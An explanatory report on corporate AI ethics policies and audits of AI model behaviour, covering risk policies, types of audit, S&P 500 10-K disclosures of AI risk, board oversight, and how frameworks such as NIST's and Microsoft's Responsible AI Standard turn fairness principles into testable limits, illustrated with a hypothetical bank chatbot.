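# Corporate AI Ethics Policies and Audits of AI Model Behaviour

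## What corporate AI risk policies and AI audits are

A corporate AI risk policy is a document that sets out what could go wrong with the AI a company builds or uses, which staff are responsible for each risk, how much of that risk the company will accept, and what people must do to stay within that limit. It may also include ethical commitments, such as treating applicants fairly or keeping customers' data private. An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the company behind it, against stated criteria, and it ends in a conclusion that other people can rely on. Outsiders can rarely see whether staff follow a company's policy, and an audit is one way to check.

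AI auditing is a young practice. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judged in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. They were writing about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, but they also think an audit of any company that builds on such a model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too.

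### What a risk policy does

An AI ethics clause is a written commitment on how a company's AI may behave or how people may use it. For example, a hypothetical bank offers its customers a chatbot, a program that answers questions about their accounts in ordinary language, and the bank's AI policy includes the clause "The chatbot must not mislead customers." On its own, this clause doesn't specify what staff should do to comply.

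The rest of the policy has to make it workable. It describes the risk more exactly, which is that a customer reads in the chat window that a transfer is free, makes the transfer, and pays a fee. It assigns an owner, say the head of retail banking, who must explain to the board why this keeps happening. It sets a limit, perhaps one misleading answer in every thousand about fees. It also requires controls, which are procedures meant to prevent or detect a failure. These might be a test of two thousand fee questions that every new version must pass before release, and a weekly reading of real conversations. The limit should come from the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional association, makes the board responsible for deciding the company's appetite for risk, and managers then run the business within it.

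In this arrangement the ethics clause sits among the principles, which are too general to test, so it remains a statement of good intentions unless someone writes a test for it. A framework that the US Treasury released for banks shows how to connect principles to tests. It contains 230 control objectives, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* describes these objectives as linked both to statements of risk and to principles of trustworthy AI. For the chatbot, the principle would be honesty, the risk would be wrong information about fees, and the control would be the two thousand questions.

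The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators, sets out principles for the statistical models that large banks use. It recommends clear policies, defined roles and "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who know the subject, are independent enough of the developers to be objective, and have enough authority to force changes. A footnote excludes generative AI, which includes chatbots, because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must use their own risk management and governance practices to decide which controls it needs, so anyone who later audits a bank's chatbot may have to judge it against standards the bank set itself.

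### Who checks inside the company

Companies commonly split the work among staff who run the controls, staff who check them, and internal auditors, a division the IIA calls the Three Lines Model. At the bank, the chatbot team runs the fee test and fixes any failures. Risk and compliance staff check whether the two thousand questions include awkward ones, such as a question that describes a fee without using the word, and press for changes. Internal auditors check that the tests took place, that the results reached the owner, and that nobody released a version that had failed. They would not normally repeat the tests. The Federal Reserve makes the same distinction for statistical models, where internal audit generally judges whether a bank's practices are rigorous and leaves validation to others.

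Each group's independence from management matters more than its daily work. Risk and compliance staff belong to management, so in the IIA's account they are never fully independent of it, whatever their reporting lines. Internal auditors answer to the board, which oversees the hiring and firing of their head, and they do not give assurance on activities for which they were recently responsible. They are still paid by the bank, however, like everyone else in this arrangement. The IIA's *Statements of Position* page records that the IIA replaced its earlier paper on the Three Lines Model on 8 July 2026, but *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the core structure remains. Internal auditors can talk to other staff and remain independent, a point the IIA repeated in *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026). Talking to the chatbot team,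 for example, helps them know what to examine.

### Four activities that go by the name of audit

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, whoever runs it. For example, an evaluator might ask the chatbot 5,000 questions about fees and find that 40 of the answers are misleading, a rate of 0.8 per cent. The evaluation does not determine whether that rate is good enough. The count also depends on how the evaluator first defined "misleading", since a true answer that leaves out a cheaper account might or might not qualify.

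An internal audit starts from the bank's own rules. The bank's auditors would ask whether the fee test was run before each release, who saw the results, and what happened to the versions that failed. Even a thorough internal audit can do little to convince outsiders. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) attributes this to organisations carrying out internal audits in different ways and rarely sharing the results externally.

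In an outside audit against criteria, an independent auditor uses a standard to decide what would count as a breach, gathers evidence without taking the bank's word for everything, and reports a conclusion. If the standard is the bank's own limit of one in a thousand, a rate of 0.8 per cent is eight times the limit, and the auditor would have to report a breach. This is a model-behaviour audit because the evidence is how the chatbot acts under test. An auditor who only interviewed managers and read minutes could also produce a proper audit, but it would be an audit of the organisation, and it could miss a chatbot that misleads people even though the committee overseeing it is exemplary. Test results can also stop applying if the company later changes the chatbot's instructions, filters or connected tools, because customers then use a different set-up from the one the auditor examined. Brundage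 and colleagues call this "configuration drift".

Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that an organisation or product meets a standard. It often follows an audit, as *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) notes. A certificate shows only that the standard was met, so its value depends on what the standard requires. If the standard requires only a named owner, a complaints procedure and a yearly review, a bank can be certified without anyone testing its chatbot.

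The word "audit" alone tells a reader little, because writers on the subject either do not separate these activities or divide them in different places. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), for instance, reserves "audit" for examinations of the technology itself and uses "assurance" for examinations of both the technology and the process around it. Many audits in the research literature also differ from what an accountant would call an audit. In the studies that *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed, most audits had no external, independent auditor, and fewer than 5% of the studies referred to an established standard or certification. This is probably partly because more than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals.

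### Six questions to ask of any audit

Better information comes from asking how the audit came about and what happened afterwards:

1. Who chose the auditor?
2. Who paid?
3. What standard applied?
4. What access did the auditor get?
5. What did the auditor or the company publish?
6. What followed from a bad result?

Who chooses and pays the auditor affects its independence, meaning its freedom from financial, personal or commercial ties that could bias its conclusions. The standard example of an auditor that lacked independence is Arthur Andersen, which audited the American energy company Enron before Enron collapsed. According to figures cited by Brundage and colleagues, Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, which put Andersen in a position to audit work it had helped to design. The chatbot's auditor would feel a milder form of the same pressure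 if the auditee, here the bank, chose the firm, paid its bill and could replace it the next year. Economists have tested this arrangement in a field trial in the Indian state of Gujarat.

An independent auditor is useful only if it is also competent, and customers can't easily judge either quality. Accreditation is official recognition that an auditing or certifying body is competent and impartial. It differs from a certificate, which covers the organisation being audited, such as a bank. Product-testing laboratories can already obtain accreditation from bodies that assess them against recognised standards. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that the field set up an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier AI.

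The standard may be a law, a published norm or the company's own policy. The company's own policy is the weakest choice when it promises very little. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer whose only claim is "we thought about safety before deploying this system". An auditor could fully confirm that claim, and nobody would learn anything useful. The bank's clause is better, but only once someone has defined "mislead" or attached a number to it.

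An auditor's access determines which failures the auditor can find. With black-box access, the auditor can only ask the system questions and read the answers, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the reasoning text a model produces before it answers. White-box access covers all of the model's internals, including its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues, 2024) argues that white-box access allows stronger attacks on a model and a more thorough interpretation of it. The paper also argues for "outside-the-box" access to documents, data and the company's own test results. For the chatbot, documents might well be the most useful. If the bank has instructed it in writing to recommend the premium account first, an auditor can read that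 in a minute, but might need thousands of questions to infer it from the answers.

Auditors often get less access than they would like. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside evaluators of frontier models had only black-box access at the end of 2025. A bank that rents its chatbot's model from a developer may not hold the weights, so it might be unable to offer auditors much more. The Federal Reserve notes that vendors of purchased models in general may not hand over code, data or methods.

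All of this affects assurance, the degree of confidence that an audit's conclusion justifies. Auditors in other industries offer either limited assurance or, after more work, reasonable assurance. Three weeks and a sample of transcripts might support the statement that nothing in the sample pointed to a breach of the chatbot clause. Stating that the bank had kept to its limit all year would require far more independent testing, and even that would not guarantee the statement was true. For frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues propose four grades, the AI Assurance Levels AAL-1 to AAL-4.

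Audit reports are usually published only in part. Brundage and colleagues would let a company's board see the full report while the public gets a redacted or summarised one. They also expect audits to allow time for repairs before publication. This is good for customers, but it means a clean report may describe a chatbot that passed only after failing an earlier test. If a bad result does become known, the bank might withdraw the chatbot, repay customers or lose a certificate. It might also change nothing, in which case the audit would seem to have served little purpose.

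### The model from accounting

People who design AI audits usually start from financial auditing because it solved a similar problem on a very large scale. Independent reviewers examine confidential records and publish a conclusion that strangers rely on when they invest. Brundage and colleagues trace modern financial auditing to the nineteenth century, when capital was flowing across borders into American railways. They apply its parts to AI almost one for one. The developer's published report on a new system corresponds to the financial statements, and the developer's safety and security measures correspond to the internal controls. They also draw warnings from financial auditing, including its weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

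Accounting also has a term, the expectations gap, for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what it actually guarantees. The term goes back to a 1974 paper by Carl Liggio, a lawyer at an accounting firm, and the gap shows little sign of closing. For *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), the accountants' association ACCA surveyed 11,000 people in eleven countries. Only 34% correctly identified the auditor's role, which is to give an opinion on whether the accounts present a true and fair view, and 55% believed that existing auditing standards would prevent companies from failing if auditors followed them.

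*Appendix C to audit market study update paper* records that some respondents to a British study of the audit market attributed public concern about audits entirely to the expectation gap, an explanation that is convenient for auditors. ACCA rejects that defence and distinguishes misunderstanding by the public from auditors' failure to meet their own standards and from a real public wish for them to do more. ICAEW's *The audit expectation gap* describes how the investor adviser PIRC went further, telling the international standard-setter that no such gap exists under the law of many countries, including Britain.

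The bank's customers could be let down in two ways. Someone who reads "independently audited" may conclude that the chatbot never gives a wrong answer, when the auditor found only that it got fewer than one in a thousand fee questions wrong in March. Or the auditor may have agreed to test the live version but tested an old one, which would let down even a customer who understood what the audit was meant to cover.

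## What S&amp;P 500 companies tell investors about AI risk and ethics

Public companies in the United States must file an annual report, the Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. The report includes a list of risk factors, which are things that could materially harm the business. Ragan's *More companies see new risks to reputation from AI* explains that companies only have to list risks that reasonable investors would think important when deciding how to invest or vote. The filings are public and follow a standard format, so researchers can compare them across companies and years. Most of the research on AI in these filings covers the S&P 500, an index of large companies that make up about 80% of the value of the US stock market.

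### How many companies name AI as a risk

The best-known figures come from the Conference Board, a think tank whose members are businesses. It counted companies that disclosed at least one material risk related to AI (*Are Companies Paying Enough Attention to AI Risks?*, 2025), and its definition of AI was broad enough to include robotics and automation (Vien, *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI*, 2025). The share of S&P 500 companies disclosing such a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 58% in 2024 (Vien, 2025) and 72% in 2025 (The Conference Board, *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*, October 2025). Between 2023 and 2025, the number of financial companies disclosing an AI risk rose from 14 to 63, and the number of health care companies from 5 to 47.

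Six months later, The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) gave 83% for 2025. The Conference Board dated this data to December 2025, whereas its earlier count of 72% included only filings available by 15 August. It did not otherwise explain the difference or mention the earlier figure. For the later cut-off to explain the gap, about 55 companies would have to be added after 15 August, although most large US companies file in the first months of the year. The researchers may also have changed what they counted. Both figures are for 2025, so the gap between them is not evidence of growth.

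In *Their capital at risk*, Greaves (2025) of the Autonomy Institute, a London research group, compared the two most recent 10-Ks for each of the 503 securities in the index (three companies have two classes of shares). His software matched the sentences in the two filings, and a language model then picked out substantive changes about AI. In 380 cases, or 76%, the company had added an AI risk or expanded its discussion of one. This count includes companies that added a single meaningful clause but excludes those that kept a long AI risk factor unchanged.

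The Autonomy figure is hard to reconcile with the Conference Board's 72%. A company that has just expanded its AI risk language must already disclose some AI risk, so at least 76% did so by 1 May 2025, before the Conference Board's August cut-off. Greaves also thinks his method is more likely to miss AI risks than to find false ones, which would make the true gap wider. The two groups probably defined AI risk differently. For example, they may have differed on whether to count a passing mention of hackers who use AI.

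For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) at Maastricht University searched more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 companies for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share of companies with such a term in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. The team checked 385 matches by hand and found only two that were not about AI, but the search counted a passing mention the same as a full page. The 43% is lower than the other figures, probably because the sample includes thousands of small companies. Companies mostly filed their reports for 2024 in early 2025, so the figure is no older than the others.

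By a still looser test, whether a company mentions AI anywhere in its 10-K, the number of S&P 500 companies rose from 55 for 2019 to 444 for 2024, according to *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026), written by two consultants for Bloomberg Government. None of these counts includes 10-Ks filed in 2026. The share of companies naming an AI risk had already reached 83%, which leaves little room for the further growth Jones expected.

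### Which risks they name

Damage to reputation was the AI risk that companies named most often in the Conference Board's October 2025 count, at 38%. Within that group, 45 companies cited AI projects that disappoint, 42 cited consumer-facing AI that might give wrong or inappropriate answers, and 24 cited privacy. Cybersecurity was named by 20% of all companies, the same share as in 2024. Among legal risks, 41 companies cited changing regulation, 12 compliance and enforcement, and 6 unsettled questions such as who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm.

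Fewer companies name the failures that an ethics policy would normally cover. Greaves found that the number citing biased AI rose in a year from 70 to 146, or about 29% of the filings. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read the filings of 50 companies closely and got a similar result. About 30% of both their randomly chosen companies and the ten largest technology companies mentioned discrimination or toxic content, though that is only a few companies in each group. Pomerantz (2026), a law firm, reports that only a handful of companies specifically address unreliable answers, despite heavy media coverage of AI systems stating falsehoods.

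The ranking of risks depends heavily on how researchers categorize them. Greaves found that 193 companies had added or expanded a risk about malicious people using AI, almost twice as many as the Conference Board's 20% for cybersecurity, partly because his category also covers impersonation and disinformation. In the Maastricht sample, companies wrote an average of eleven sentences on legal risks and only two on reputation. Jones said that the Conference Board's reputation category could include bias, misinformation and lapses in privacy, which the Maastricht team classified as risks to society. A sentence about a biased hiring tool might therefore fall under reputation in the Conference Board's study but under risks to society in the Maastricht one.

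### Why a risk factor is not an ethical commitment

The hypothetical bank with the chatbot might write in its 10-K, "Our chatbot may give customers misleading information, which could harm our reputation." This would be a fair warning to investors, but the bank could repeat it every year without correcting any of the chatbot's answers. An auditor could test whether the bank keeps the promise in its ethics clause, but could at most check whether the risk factor was honest.

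Risk factors also describe harm to the company, and they cover harm to other people only if it could in turn affect the company. Only six companies in Greaves's study mentioned AI displacing workers. One was Essex Property Trust, which rents out homes in California and Seattle and listed layoffs caused by AI among the things that could reduce demand for housing. JPMorgan mentioned the effect of job losses on employee morale and retention. Both are reasonable things to tell shareholders, but neither company was promising anything to the people who might lose their jobs.

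Far fewer companies make public commitments about AI than warn investors about its risks. Among the 3,048 US companies in ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), 9% acknowledged having an AI policy and 8% disclosed that the board oversees AI. More companies have AI principles than publish them. In a Conference Board survey of 130 executives, 63% reported a company-wide framework or set of principles (Morrison, *AI Governance*, 2026).

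### A vague warning and a specific one

Meta warned investors that "there can be no assurance" that AI will improve its products or profits. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, used the same phrase in an almost identical sentence. The warning would be true of nearly any company that uses AI, so investors learn nothing specific to Meta or Palantir from it.

GE HealthCare, which makes medical equipment, warned more specifically that it may have limited rights to see the intellectual property behind the generative AI models it uses but did not build. That could leave it unable to "independently verify" that the models are reliable, in an industry where regulators often expect it to explain how its products work.

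Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the largest technology companies often blamed harm to society on other people misusing AI and rarely on their own systems. They also found boilerplate in every group of companies they studied, although they did not measure how much of the text it made up. Some of the boilerplate probably comes from the way lawyers write. *The Most Common AI "Risk Factor" Categories*, a guide by the law firm Cooley, includes sample wording about "additional compliance burdens" from new AI rules, and a Blackstone infrastructure fund used the same three words in its filing. The phrase is a stock one, so this doesn't show that either copied the other.

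### Why companies disclose

Companies have a legal reason to name a risk early, because they can point to the warning if the risk materialises and shareholders sue. The warning must also be up to date. Greaves describes a 2023 case in which a federal appeals court let shareholders' fraud claims against Meta go ahead because the company had presented misuse of user data as a possibility when the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused it. Adding a paragraph takes little effort and could help a company avoid a lawsuit. Anthony Goodman, who advises boards, says in Korn Ferry's *AI Risks* that leaving AI risks out is more of an issue than mentioning them.

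Companies also risk being accused of "AI washing", or exaggerating what their AI can do or how much they use it. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, repeatedly warned companies against it, and the SEC later charged Presto Automation, a restaurant-technology company, over misleading statements about its AI product. A company that praises its AI to investors therefore has an incentive to put the caveats in writing too. However, the largest companies have so far faced little danger from the SEC in practice. Consultants writing for Bloomberg Government found that the SEC had brought 23 AI-related actions in federal court since 2000, of which only three involved public companies, all small.

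Imitation probably explains part of the growth too. In *What Corporate America Fears About AI*, Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2025), lawyers at Jones Walker, call the drafting of risk factors "inherently defensive" and say that companies often take their peers' filings into account. In the Maastricht data, 26% of companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business. Imitation would produce this pattern, but a company that doesn't use AI may also have good reason to fear hackers or competitors who do.

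Jones prefers a simpler explanation, that AI has moved from small trials into the core of many businesses. This surely explains part of the increase. But more companies would also name AI if they feared lawsuits more or were reading each other's filings, and the counts don't show how much of the increase comes from each cause.

### How much investors can learn

Naming AI as a risk set a company apart when 12% of S&P 500 companies did it, but it hardly does at 72% or 83%. Investors might learn more from asking why a company has left AI out. Jones suggested two innocent reasons: some companies' disclosures have not caught up with what they do, and others may include AI under cybersecurity without saying much about it.

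Changes in wording may be more informative. Greaves cites research by Morgan Stanley and others showing that companies that make notable changes to their risk factors often underperform. That research concerned risk language in general and is unlikely to apply neatly to a year in which three quarters of the index changed what they said about AI. Individual edits can still be revealing. Intel changed its warning that attackers "may leverage" AI to say a year later that they "are leveraging" it. eBay disclosed that someone had used AI to imitate a senior leader's voice in a failed attack. Both companies were describing something they believed was already happening, which is harder to dismiss as legal precaution.

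Cybersecurity is a precedent for regulating what companies disclose about AI. Companies wrote more about cyber risks after the SEC issued guidance, but researchers still disagree about whether the disclosures got better, according to earlier studies reviewed by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues. In 2023 the SEC adopted rules that also require companies to report how they govern and manage those risks. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recommend similar rules for AI, especially for the companies most involved in developing it. Investors could then compare what a company does with how it says it manages AI risks, which they can't do if it only lists what might go wrong.

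### What directors know about AI

Directors' disclosed AI expertise has grown far more slowly than companies' disclosures about AI. Between 2021 and 2025, AI expertise among S&P 500 directors rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, while technology expertise rose from 20% to 51% and cybersecurity expertise from 15% to 27%, according to The Conference Board. Its release is unclear on whether these are shares of directors or of companies with such a director, but AI expertise is rare either way. In the accompanying survey, 23% of executives called their board highly fluent in AI, 51% moderately fluent, and 25% saw little or no fluency.

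These figures may make boards look less prepared than they are. Directors can learn about AI without listing it as a skill, and in The Conference Board's *AI Is Scaling Fast* (2026), Jones doubted that anyone wants a board full of AI engineers. Morrison reports that most boards learn through discussion at their regular meetings, and about half get briefings from managers or experts. But some directors are then learning about AI from the managers they oversee.

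Directors need to know enough to question what managers tell them. The hypothetical bank might allow two misleading answers in its test of two thousand questions, because a chatbot exactly at the board's limit of one in a thousand would give two on average. A chatbot that misled customers twice as often as the board allows would then pass about one test in four. A director who knew some statistics could spot this and ask for a longer test, even without any background in AI.

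## How an AI ethics commitment becomes a rule inside a company

Before a director can question a test, someone at the company must have turned a principle such as fairness into a limit and made a particular person responsible for staying within it. Large companies tell shareholders little about that work and mostly describe how a board committee oversees AI. Microsoft has also published the rules its product teams follow, which show more of what happens below the board.

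### What companies tell shareholders

Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote at shareholder meetings, studied the 2025 proxy statements of the S&P 100, a group of very large companies within the S&P 500. Companies send these statements to shareholders before annual meetings. Wenger's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* reported in March 2026 that 54% of these companies described how the board oversees AI, and 45% had an AI policy or clearly described the ethical rules that govern their use of AI. Only 28% did both, so about 29% did neither, and 17% had a policy or described such rules but disclosed no board oversight of AI.

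In Glass Lewis's 2024 survey, 65% of US investors thought all companies should clearly disclose how the board oversees AI governance and AI ethics, and 49% wanted companies to write that oversight into a committee charter or similar document. Wenger doesn't report how many investors answered. Investors may demand less when they vote than their answers suggest, since 67% said in the 2025 survey that they judge AI issues case by case. Shareholders submitted nine proposals about companies' use of AI in 2025, the same number as in 2024.

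Wenger looked more closely at three companies. Meta assigns AI oversight to its Privacy and Product Compliance Committee, whose duties include AI "development and implementation" and related risks. Meta's proxy statement identifies the committee and what it oversees but includes little else, and omits directors' AI skills and training.

Citigroup's Technology Committee reviews what managers tell it about the bank's "policies, practices and standards" for generative AI. Shareholders therefore learn that Citigroup has rules, but not what the rules require. The bank trains its directors on AI but identified none with specific AI expertise.

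Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer, disclosed the most. Its full board has primary responsibility for AI. One committee discusses AI in finance and accounting, another covers classified programmes, and a third oversees a sustainability plan that includes a goal of training AI developers to apply ethical principles through systems engineering. This goal is closer to developers' daily work than anything Wenger quotes from the other two companies, but the training does not guarantee that the systems they build will be fair.

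Wenger suggests that Lockheed's disclosure may explain why it faced no shareholder proposals on AI while Meta faced several. The companies' different businesses seem at least as likely an explanation. Meta runs social networks that children use, and one of the proposals concerned deepfakes and child exploitation, which is unlikely to come up at an arms manufacturer.

All three companies may publish more outside their proxy statements, but none of the passages Wenger quotes from them sets a limit that a test could show the company had broken.

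### The NIST template

Companies that want to write the missing rules can start from the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), published by the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose the hypothetical bank lets customers speak to its chatbot by phone, and its staff worry that the chatbot will understand some accents less well than others.

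Under "govern", the bank decides who is responsible for the phone service and how many errors it will accept. Under "map", staff work out who will call, how those people speak, and what happens to callers the system misunderstands. Under "measure", they play the system recordings of different speakers and count the errors. Under "manage", they act on the results, perhaps by delaying the launch or passing difficult calls to a person. Governing covers the whole company, while staff can repeat the other three functions for each system.

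The framework lists fairness, with harmful biases managed, among the characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. NIST wrote it for organisations of every size and industry, so it sets no pass mark for fairness. The bank could carry out all four functions conscientiously and still choose a lenient limit. Use of the framework is voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, and unlike the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, it does not lead to a certificate. NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and proposed another for critical infrastructure in April 2026.

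NIST is now replacing the framework. In July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. On 9 December 2026, NIST released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment (NIST, 2026). The emblem published with the draft still shows the same four functions.

"SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", a term US agencies adopted after an executive order published in October 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, defines it in a guide for its examiners (OCC (2026)) as the technologies previously called AI, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term would therefore cover the bank's chatbot, not only machines cleverer than people.

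The revision matters to any company that borrows its definitions from NIST. If the bank promises "fairness as described by NIST" without naming a version, the meaning of that promise could change even if the bank never edits it.

### Listing, ranking and approving uses

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard, v2* (June 2022) shows how a company can fill in such a template. Before development starts, a product team must complete an impact assessment that describes each intended use of the system and the people it could affect. The team then needs approval from designated reviewers. It must update the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds a use, and before each new stage of release. The assessments give the company a list of its AI systems and their purposes.

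The team also has to classify the system by its uses. Some uses are "Restricted" and have their own rules. Others are "Sensitive", and the team must report them to the Office of Responsible AI, a central group whose review can add further requirements. Microsoft defines both categories outside the standard, so someone reading only the standard can't tell whether a particular product would need the extra review.

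The OCC suggests that examiners rank uses by what could go wrong, how much authority the bank has given the system, and how closely people supervise it. Technical sophistication matters less. In its example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, the bank's phone service would rank higher if it began transferring money, even if its model stayed the same.

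The OCC's guide partly fills the gap that the Federal Reserve's guidance leaves for generative AI. It covers sixteen parts of a bank's controls, including permitted uses, testing, suppliers and internal audit. But the OCC calls its considerations "illustrative" and does not require banks to set a separate risk appetite for AI.

If evidence shows that a system is unfit for one of its intended uses, Microsoft's standard also requires the team either to withdraw that use and tell existing customers, to fix the problem, or to discontinue the system. The standard does not specify who chooses among these options, though that choice may be the most important decision in the process.

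### From "fair" to a number

"We are committed to fairness" can't be audited because no evidence could contradict it. Even if everyone at a bank is sincere about the commitment, the bank's phone service may recognise the speech of a caller from London more accurately than that of a caller from Glasgow.

Microsoft's fairness rules break the commitment into smaller decisions. One rule covers quality of service, meaning whether a product works about as well for one group as for another. The table applies this rule to the bank's phone service, using invented numbers.

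| Step | The bank's phone service | What Microsoft asks of its teams |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The service works equally well whatever a caller's accent | Similar quality of service across demographic groups |
| Requirement | Six listed groups of speakers must get similar results | Choose the groups most at risk, including combinations such as older women |
| Test | 10,000 recorded requests from each group before every release | Choose the measures and test data, test before release, and decide how often to repeat the test |
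| Threshold | At most 5% errors in any group, and at most 2 percentage points between the best and worst | Set any minimum level of performance and a maximum gap between groups |
| Owner | The head of phone banking | List the people responsible for managing and overseeing the system |
| Record | The results, the version tested and any exceptions | Document the results and tell customers about remaining gaps |

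Microsoft gives no number for the maximum gap. This is reasonable, since a gap that is tolerable in a dictation program could be dangerous in a hospital. It also means that the team building the product sets its own limit.

Teams can measure the gap in absolute or relative terms, and the choice can determine whether the service passes. Suppose the phone service misunderstands 1% of requests from one group and 2% from another. The gap of one percentage point is within the bank's two-point limit, but the second group's error rate is twice as high. If the rates were 20% and 23%, the service would exceed the limit, although the second group's error rate would be only 15% higher.

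The word "fair" can also mean different things. Microsoft has a separate rule for systems that affect who gets loans, jobs, housing and similar opportunities, which requires the team to limit differences in how often each group receives them. A lending model might predict repayment equally accurately for men and women but approve 60% of the men and 45% of the women. It would meet a limit on differences in accuracy but exceed a ten-point limit on differences in approval rates. A bank that promises fair lending should specify whether it means similar accuracy or similar approval rates.

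The test also needs enough recordings. If error rates are around 5% and each group has 1,000 recordings, chance alone could easily move the measured gap between two groups by nearly two points in either direction, which is about as large as the limit. With 10,000 recordings per group, this falls to about 0.6 points. The recordings should come from many different speakers, or the test will mostly measure how well the system understands a few people.

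Under Microsoft's standard, a product can still be released if its fairness gap exceeds the target. The team must rework the design to try to reduce the gap, document any "justifiable factors" behind what remains, such as background noise, and tell customers about gaps that may still exceed the target. One good argument for this flexibility is that withdrawing a speech service that works well for most people might not help those it serves badly. But an auditor could correctly find that a product missed its fairness target and still complied with the standard, which would surprise customers who took "target maximum" to mean a strict limit.

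The bank could avoid that confusion by stating what happens when the service fails. An auditable version of its clause might read:

> Before each release, the head of phone banking will test the service on at least 10,000 recorded requests from each of the six groups in Annex A. The bank will not release a version that misunderstands more than 5% of requests from any group, or whose error rates for any two groups differ by more than 2 percentage points. Only the chief risk officer may grant an exception, in writing and for no more than 90 days, and must report it to the board's risk committee at its next meeting. The bank will keep the recordings, results and exceptions for seven years.

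An auditor could rerun this test, compare the results with the bank's records, and look for releases the bank didn't test. The auditor should also check when the bank set its limits, because a team that has seen its results can choose a limit it already meets. The clause would still need an annex that defines "misunderstands", since a system might mishear a word and give the right answer anyway. The wording lets an outsider discover that the bank has broken its promise, but it doesn't make the bank fair, and six groups may be too few.

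### Suppliers and incidents

If the bank rents its speech model, keeping its promise depends partly on the supplier. Microsoft's standard requires it to tell customers what a system can do, where it works less well, and which groups may get worse results. This information would help the bank choose a model, but the bank would still need to run its own test, because Microsoft's recordings may sound nothing like a customer calling from a bus. The bank would also want the supplier to agree to give notice before changing the model, let an outside auditor test it, and report failures promptly. Microsoft's standard sets no such terms for Microsoft's own suppliers.

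Estimates of how many companies check their suppliers vary widely, even within one survey. AuditBoard, which sells audit and risk management software, reported that 40% of organisations evaluate third-party models. HRD's *Few employers have fully implemented AI governance* reports that, in the same survey, 67% carry out formal risk assessments of third-party AI systems. The figures probably differ because a company can complete a risk assessment by sending the supplier a questionnaire, without testing the model.

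Once a system is in use, Microsoft requires its teams to monitor it and to give customers and the public ways to report problems. Teams must also plan how to withdraw a faulty version and record how long that would take. They escalate unresolved issues to the Office of Responsible AI, but the standard has no rule on when the Office must inform Microsoft's board. Citigroup's disclosure covers the last step, in which a board committee receives information from managers. An outsider can't trace a complaint from customer to director at either company.

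The bank could close this gap with a rule that any breach of the fairness limit reaches the risk committee within ten days. It would also have to decide how to describe the breach. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced draft guidance on combining technology risks, including those from AI, and expressing them in financial, mission and reputational terms. Executives could then compare an AI failure with other risks, such as a lawsuit or a flood. But poor service to a small group of callers might cost the bank very little and so rank low on a list ordered by financial loss. A separate trigger for breaches of ethical limits would still bring such cases to the board.

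### How many companies test what they promise

The broadest recent evidence comes from UNESCO and Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), which used public disclosures and survey responses from 2,972 companies in 11 sectors (Digital Watch, *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*). It found that 44% of the companies had an AI strategy and one in ten had publicly committed to an AI governance framework. According to Thomson Reuters, 72% conducted no AI impact assessments and fewer than one in ten assessed the effects of AI on ethics or human rights. The true figures may be better, because companies that carry out assessments without publishing them could appear to do none.

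Surveys of companies avoid that problem but rely on respondents to describe their employers accurately. In Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey*, 75% of organisations had a policy on using AI, 54% had a plan for responding to incidents, and 48% monitored their live AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse. If these percentages describe the same respondents, between 36% and 69% of the organisations with a policy did not monitor their systems. Some may have had nothing to monitor, since only 30% of organisations had put generative AI into live use. That could also help explain why just 9% of small companies monitored their systems.

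EY's *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025) found a similar gap among companies already using AI widely. Nearly three-quarters had integrated it into initiatives across the organisation, but only a third had responsible controls for their current models. EY sells advice on AI governance, so it stands to gain from reporting a large gap.

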